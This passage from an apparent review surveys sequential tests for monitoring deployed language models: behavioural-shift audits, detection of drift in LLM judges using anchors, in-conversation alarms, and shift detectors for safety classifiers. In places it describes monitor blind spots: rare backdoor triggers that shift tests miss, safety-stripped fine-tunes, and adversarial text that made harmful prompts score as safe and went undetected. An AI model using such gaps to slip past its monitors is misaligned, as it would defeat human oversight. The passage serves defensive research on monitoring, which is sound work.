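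To judge each version separately, the company needs a new test for each. To keep the total false alarm rate at 5%, it can allow version k a rate of 5%/(k(k + 1)). The first version gets 2.5% and the twelfth about 0.03%. By the same calculation as before, the test of the twelfth version needs about 2.7 times as many labels as a single test at 5%. If an alarm only leads to an audit, the company can instead use an e-detector, which needs fewer labels.

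## Experiments on language models

A company can start a new test for each version of its assistant only if it knows when the version changed. Some changes are hard to notice. Xie notes that prompts, retrieval systems, tools, user feedback and refusal policies can all drift. In the question-answering experiment by Zhang and colleagues, described earlier, the monitor had some true labels and a tolerance, so an alarm meant that the error rate had risen too far. Most other experiments on language models test a different hypothesis, and their alarms may mean only that a model, a judge or the traffic has changed.

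### A changed model on the same prompts

A regulator that has approved a model may want to know whether the company still runs the same one. For this purpose Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, designed a sequential test that needs only the models' replies. The auditor sends each prompt to the approved version and the current one, and a scoring function rates both replies between 0 and 1, for instance for toxicity. A small neural network φ, trained on earlier scores, sets the bet. If b is the approved version's score and b′ the current version's, the wealth becomes

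W_t = W_{t−1} × (1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / exp(ε).

Suppose the network has learned that the current version is more toxic than the old one, so it gives mild replies a value of 0.2 and toxic ones −0.2. A mild reply from the old version and a toxic one from the current version multiply the wealth by 1.4 before the division, and the opposite pair multiplies it by 0.6. The network's values always stay between −½ and ½, so the wealth never becomes negative.

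The tolerance ε is the largest distance between the two score distributions that the test allows. This distance is the largest average difference φ(b) − φ(b′) that any permitted network could achieve. If the true distance is at most ε, the numerator averages at most 1 + ε, and so at most exp(ε). The wealth is then not expected to grow, and Ville's inequality limits false alarms. A tolerance also slows detection. With ε = 0.0038, dividing by exp(ε) at each prompt would alone reduce the wealth by a factor of about 45 over 1,000 prompts.

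Both versions answer the same prompts, so the test detects changes in the model rather than changes in the prompts. The auditor has to keep the approved version running, or at least store its replies.

In their first experiments, Richter and colleagues fine-tuned three small models (Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral) to remove their safety training, and saved ten altered versions of each. They used prompts from a collection designed to elicit toxic text, and set the tolerance to zero and the false alarm rate to 5%. For Llama 3, the test detected even the least altered versions in almost 80% of runs of up to 2,000 prompts. It needed only hundreds of prompts to detect more heavily altered versions. When both sets of replies came from the same model, the test raised an alarm in fewer than 5% of runs.

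They then fine-tuned Llama 3 on five groups of tasks unrelated to safety. Average toxicity rose, and the most toxic variant, trained to describe code, detect stereotypes and alter sentences, was more toxic than a version deliberately tuned to refuse less. They set the tolerance to 0.0038, the distance they measured when they changed only the original model's sampling settings. The test detected all five variants in every run. It detected a variant less often, as it should, when they raised the tolerance towards that variant's own distance from the original.

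In the translation experiment, the tolerance was the distance between Llama 3's translations with and without worked examples in the prompt. The researchers compared Llama 3 with Aya-23-8B, a multilingual model, and the test raised an alarm in nearly all of 32 runs after only 100 prompts. But Aya translated much better, averaging 0.297 on a standard measure of translation quality, compared with 0.168 for Llama 3. The tolerance limits the size of a change in either direction, so an improvement can set off the alarm as easily as a decline.

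An auditor could make the test one-sided by allowing only networks whose value falls as toxicity rises. A change that lowered every toxicity score would then satisfy the null hypothesis. Richter and colleagues did not test this version.

They warn that the test is not designed for isolated changes such as backdoors, where a model misbehaves only when it receives a particular trigger. A backdoor that altered one reply in 10,000 would change the distance by at most 0.0001, far below even their strictest positive tolerance. The change would exceed a tolerance of zero, but ordinary prompts would hardly ever contain the trigger.

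A user who has access only to the current model can still look for changes. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) search for prompts on which a model's two most probable first words are nearly tied. Most prompts always produce the same first word when the output's randomness is set to its minimum, but the first word still varies when these prompts are repeated. Even a tiny change in the model can break the tie, which a few short queries reveal. The method cost about a thirtieth as much as the next cheapest one that relies only on the model's output. The researchers applied it to 131 public endpoints from 34 providers.

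Such changes do happen unannounced. Chauvin and colleagues mention infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that degraded replies for weeks before anyone detected them and, at their peak, affected 16% of requests to one model. But their null hypothesis is that the model has not changed, so a safety improvement, a cheaper compressed copy and a serious fault would all make it false, and a broken tie does not show which of them occurred.

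*Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) proposes a test for systems that retrieve documents before answering. The test targets harm more directly and remains valid when the operator replaces the model. Its null hypothesis is that every deployed version keeps its miss rate within an allowance certified for that version. The null therefore still holds if a new version behaves differently but stays within its allowance. The permitted false alarm rate covers both the evidence collected in deployment and errors in the certificates.

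### When the judge changes

In Richter and colleagues' test, the same scoring function rates both replies, so a change in the scoring affects both. A monitor that compares today's scores with an old baseline lacks this protection. If the judge is a commercial model, its provider may update it without notice, and the scores may fall even though the product is as good as before. Li combines two sets of wealth processes to determine whether the judge or the product has changed.

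The main monitor tracks product quality. A weaker judge rates every reply, a stronger judge rates a random 30%, and the monitor uses the stronger judge's ratings to correct the weaker judge's. For each combination of property and topic, the null hypothesis is that the stronger judge's average rating has fallen by no more than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the stronger judge's ratings are accurate, this is a test for harmful shift that measures loss in quality instead of an error rate.

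The second set of processes uses anchors, which are old replies that people have rated and that never change. In the main configuration there are 200 of them. After every five new replies, the current judge rates one randomly chosen anchor again, and the monitor records

g = (judge's rating − human rating + 1) / 2.

Before monitoring starts, the judge rates all the anchors once, which gives the baseline for g. For each property, one gambler then bets that g has risen and another that it has fallen. With five properties there are ten games, so a permitted false alarm rate of 10% puts the alarm threshold at 100. The product's new replies never enter these games, so only a change in the judge can make their null hypothesis false.

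A worse judge can set off both the main alarm and the anchor alarm, so Li combines them using a guard window of W replies. If the anchor alarm comes first, or within W replies after the main alarm, the team concludes that the judge has changed. If the main alarm comes and no anchor alarm follows within W replies, the team concludes that the product has declined. With W = 300, a team waits for 300 more replies after a main alarm before it blames the product. If only the product has declined, the chance of blaming the judge is at most 10%, however long the window.

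Li tested this on two public datasets of human-rated text, assistant replies and summaries. Each condition had 60 runs of 1,200 items, with the change after item 300. In one experiment, Gemini 3.5 Flash silently replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the strong judge. The new judge was slightly more lenient on most properties, by at most 0.072. On the assistant replies, the anchors detected the change in all 60 runs, after a median of 498 items. On the summaries, they detected it in 50 runs. With only 50 anchors and one rating every 20 items, they detected it in only 4 of 60 runs on each dataset.

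The monitor never attributed this change to the product. This was partly inevitable, because the main monitor reacts only to falling scores and a more lenient judge raises them. Leniency is still worth detecting because it can hide a real decline. If a drop in quality lowered scores by 0.07 and leniency raised them by 0.07, the average score would stay the same.

A harder test used a stricter prompt, which told the strong judge to reserve the top mark for flawless work and to choose the lower score when in doubt. The average rating for helpfulness fell by 0.152, three times the tolerance, although the replies were the same. In half of the 120 runs, Li also simulated a real decline in the product. The table gives the number of runs on the assistant replies in which the verdict blamed the product:

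| Guard window | Judge changed, product unchanged (60 runs) | Both changed (60 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 items | 10 | 19 |
| 150 items | 8 | 10 |
| 300 items | 3 | 7 |

With the longest window, the verdict was "judge" in 110 of 120 runs. On the summaries, it was "judge" in all 120, because the strict prompt lowered scores further and the anchors reacted sooner. Li counts these verdicts as correct. A "judge" verdict means that nobody should trust the main monitor until the company has replaced the judge or measured a new baseline. It doesn't rule out a decline in the product, which had also occurred in 53 of the 110 runs.

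Li also compared the anchor games with simpler ways of analysing the same anchor ratings. One common method, a rolling z-test, compares the average of the most recent ratings with the baseline after every new rating. At a nominal level of 5%, it raised a false alarm in 75% of streams of assistant replies in which nothing had changed, compared with 3% for the anchor games. Page–Hinkley, a classical change detector, had a false alarm rate of 8% with a threshold calibrated on streams without drift, but it detected the silent version change in only 8% of runs. The anchor games detected it in 97% of runs in this comparison, which suggests that two of the 60 detections reported above were false alarms raised before the change.

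A pooled test never detected the decline mentioned earlier, in which only replies to creative requests became less helpful and the cheap judge still rated them highly. In the main configuration, the separate tests detected a decline of this kind in 41 of 60 runs, and tests using the summaries detected it in 56 of 60. Power varied widely between topics and properties, and for some combinations it was zero.

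### What anchors can miss

Anchors show when the judge has changed, but an unchanged judge can also become less accurate when the traffic changes, as in the earlier crime fiction example. Its scores on the anchors would stay the same, so if its errors set off the main alarm, the verdict would wrongly be that the product had declined. Fresh human labels from current traffic would reveal the mistake.

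Li also acknowledges that the anchor games can miss a judge that has changed on only one topic, such as code, because they pool all topics. Li adds that the human ratings can become outdated if people's standards change, in which case the company has to rate the anchors again.

The experiments concerned quality, and rare harms would need a different choice of anchors. If one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, 200 randomly chosen anchors have only an 18% chance of including a harmful one. The company would have to add harmful conversations deliberately. It would also have to run separate games for harmful and harmless anchors, because opposite errors can cancel out in a combined set. With equal numbers of both, for example, the average gap would stay the same if the judge missed ten percentage points more of the harmful conversations and wrongly flagged ten points more of the harmless ones.

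### Alarms inside one conversation

Other researchers apply sequential tests to a single piece of work while a model is still producing it. In *E-valuator*, Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025) study AI agents that solve a problem in several steps. After each step, a verifier model scores the work so far. The null hypothesis is that the attempt will end in a correct answer, and an alarm lets the user stop a failing attempt early.

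The test statistic is the probability of the scores so far among failed attempts divided by their probability among successful ones. By Bayes' rule,

M_t = (1 − g_t)/g_t × π/(1 − π),

where π is the overall share of successful attempts and g_t is the probability of success given the scores up to step t. Suppose 80% of attempts succeed, but after the third step the scores suggest only a 50% chance. Then M₃ = 1 × 0.8/0.2 = 4, so these scores are four times as common in failed attempts.

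If g_t were exact, M_t would be a wealth process and the alarm threshold could be 1/δ. But a classifier has to estimate g_t, so Sadhuka and colleagues set the threshold using attempts known to have succeeded. They record the highest value of M_t in each attempt and choose a threshold that few of the attempts would have crossed. With their way of dividing a 5% false alarm rate, this requires at least 116 successful attempts.

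Sadhuka and colleagues tested the method on six sets of mathematical problems and factual questions. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, they permitted a false alarm rate of 40%. The test stopped 78% of failing attempts and 31% of successful ones. A threshold on the verifier's latest score, calibrated in the same way, stopped 36% of failing attempts and 12% of successful ones. The sequential test caught more than twice as many failures but also raised more than twice as many false alarms. They suggest detecting harmful behaviour as a future application.

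Schirmer and colleagues tested that application and found a simpler rule did about as well. The rule raises an alarm the first time the verifier's score falls below a fixed threshold. They choose the threshold by running the rule on a calibration set of labelled conversations and limiting the share of safe ones it flags. With 999 safe conversations and a target of 5%, the rule may flag at most 49, because (49 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 5%. This controls the false alarm rate on average over possible calibration sets. A stricter version keeps the rate below the target for all but a small share of those sets.

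The researchers compared these thresholds with two versions of the e-valuator on three kinds of output:

- *Mathematics.* Claude Haiku 4.5 and a much weaker model, Mistral-7B, solved problems step by step. The e-valuators caught somewhat more wrong solutions, but the simple thresholds caught them sooner, after about half of the steps.
- *Conversations with people trying to elicit harm.* Llama Guard, a general safety classifier, supplied the scores. The calibrated e-valuator had the highest power, but every method caught fewer than 80% of the harmful conversations.
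- *Single harmful replies.* The verifier had learned to recognise harm word by word on similar data. The simple thresholds had the highest power, close to 100%.

The e-valuator with the theoretical threshold 1/δ exceeded its false alarm targets of 5% and 10% for Mistral because its estimated ratios were inexact. The other methods stayed within their targets. The quality of the verifier mattered more than the choice of rule. When the researchers replaced the verifier for Mistral's mathematics with the model's own confidence in its words, power fell from over 90% to about 50% at a false alarm rate near 30%.

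### One conversation and a stream of conversations

In these studies, the false alarm rate is the chance of an alarm in one safe conversation, because the monitor restarts with each new conversation. A risk monitor's rate instead covers its whole lifetime. For the hypothetical assistant with 100,000 conversations a day, of which 100 are harmful, a rate of 5% means about 5,000 false alarms a day. If the monitor catches 80% of the harmful conversations, only 80 of the roughly 5,075 daily alarms, or 1.6%, are correct.

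That may be acceptable if an alarm only sends the conversation to a stronger verifier, but such an alarm would be a poor reason to conclude that the assistant had become less safe. A risk monitor can show that the harm rate has doubled without identifying the next harmful conversation in time to stop it. Because neither guarantee implies the other, a company needs both kinds of alarm.

The guarantee within conversations also assumes that calibration and deployment conversations come from the same distribution, which is what tests for distribution shift are meant to check. Suppose the monitor raises false alarms in 4% of short safe conversations and 14% of long ones, where the score has more chances to fall below the threshold. If 10% of the calibration conversations were long, the overall rate was 5%. If half of the conversations in deployment are long, the rate rises to 9%, although the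 assistant and the monitor are unchanged.

A risk test can detect this failure. The company labels randomly chosen conversations, keeps the safe ones, and counts a loss of 1 for each one the monitor flagged. Suppose the ceiling on the average loss is 5%, the test's lifetime false alarm rate is 5%, and the monitor actually flags 9% of safe conversations. By the calculation used earlier, the best bet then needs about 220 safe conversations. The company could use a similar test for the share of harmful conversations that the monitor misses, but harmful conversations are much harder to find.

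### Changes in prompts, scores and documents

In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) monitors the scores that a safety classifier gives to a stream of incoming prompts, without using true labels. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with a fixed reference sample. Leong set the alarm threshold using simulated streams without a shift, so the threshold controls false alarms only over streams of the simulated length, not over the monitor's lifetime.

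Each of the 800 test streams began with 500 harmless prompts, followed by 300 from a different source, such as rephrased harmful requests or known jailbreaks (prompts written to defeat safeguards). The monitor raised an alarm on all 800. Leong counts 694 of these, or 86.8%, as valid detections. In the other 106, the alarm came before the change, or a matching stream without a change also triggered one. With a window of 100 scores, valid alarms came an average of about 40 prompts after the change.

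As Leong states, these figures measure how well the monitor detects a change in the scores, not a loss of accuracy. The new prompts were mostly harmful, so the monitor would have raised an alarm even if the classifier had recognised every one of them. In one of the five kinds of shift, the software cut long prompts to their first 1,000 characters, which left only harmless text in two thirds of the examples. The monitor still detected this shift quickly, because unfamiliar harmless text also changes the scores.

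A more varied set of prompts can cause alarms even when the prompts are harmless. When Leong replaced the uniform reference prompts with a mixture that included creative writing, code and longer conversations, the false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Setting new thresholds based on the mixture reduced the rate to 2.6%. Leong had already removed every prompt that the classifier scored as probably unsafe, including 62% of the creative-writing prompts, so the mixture was milder than the traffic it was meant to represent.

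The monitor did worst on the change that most clearly harmed the classifier. Leong collected 22 harmful prompts with added text that made one classifier score them as safe. The monitor tracking that classifier's scores missed the change in 38 of 40 runs because the scores looked like those of ordinary traffic. The sample was too small to estimate a detection rate, and in four cases the software cut off the added text, but the result agrees with the earlier example of confident errors.

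Leong also tried a betting test on the same scores. With equal reference data, it took 35.7 prompts on average to detect a shift, against 27.5 for the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. This extra delay is small given that the betting test limits the chance of a false alarm however long it runs. But that guarantee requires the true average score before the shift, which Leong had to estimate from 500 scores. In simulated streams of 500 prompts, using the estimate raised the false alarm rate from at most 0.8% to as much as 4.5%. The error in the estimate is permanent, so false alarms would become more frequent in longer streams.

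*Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the difficulty of deciding beforehand what to measure in text or images. Before each new item arrives, the gambler uses everything observed so far to choose a function f that should give higher values after the change. The detector then follows the Shiryaev–Roberts rule described earlier, with 1 + λ(f(X_t) − average of f over the calibration set) as the factor for each new item X_t.

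In one version, a language model reads the stream and proposes yes-or-no questions. Zhou and colleagues tried it on restaurant reviews, where the share that mentioned ambiance rose from 52% to 88%. The language model soon proposed asking whether a review mentioned ambiance. This version detected the shift faster than the other practical methods, and much faster than detectors whose measure the researchers had fixed in advance.

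The null hypothesis is that the distribution has not changed at all. The guarantee concerns the average run length, not the lifetime false alarm rate. It is asymptotic, so it becomes exact only as the calibration set grows, but in the experiments false alarms stayed under control with only 30 calibration items. An individual user may still draw an unrepresentative calibration set. For example, if half of all old documents have some feature but only 12 of the 30 calibration documents do, ordinary new documents will seem to show a lasting rise of ten percentage points whenever the gambler bets on that feature.

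The most realistic experiment used clinical notes drafted by an AI system at the University of California, San Francisco, and doctors' edits to them. Zhou and colleagues built streams from notes written within 60 days before and after a known update to the model. The adaptive detectors found the change much faster than the fixed ones. But the update had made drafts more concise, and doctors less often had to restructure them or remove irrelevant text. Many rheumatologists also reported that the notes had improved. The detectors correctly rejected the null hypothesis of no change, but the same alarm would have been false if the null hypothesis had been no harm.

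The proposed questions can help staff tell the two apart. The hospital's AI team found that version more useful because a question such as whether the draft contains unnecessary information is much easier to act on than a shift in a list of several hundred numbers. Staff could also restrict the gambler to questions about errors that matter, such as whether a doctor had to correct a dose. But the test would still have no tolerance, and a rise in corrections could mean that doctors were reading more carefully.

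*Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety* compares a model's internal activity on batches of prompts with its activity on attack-free traffic. An alarm therefore shows that the activity differs between the two, not that more attacks are succeeding.

### Use on live traffic

None of these experiments used a developer's live traffic to test for a rise in true risk with a lifetime limit on false alarms. Li replayed stored texts, Leong assembled artificial streams, and Zhou and colleagues used past hospital records. Chauvin and colleagues queried live services, but from outside and with their own prompts. No developer appears to have described such a test in a research preprint, though companies may run one internally or document it elsewhere.

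*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes anytime-valid methods as suitable for judging whether the evidence about a system that makes risk decisions is still good enough while true outcomes are delayed. It adds that nobody has yet applied them to that task.
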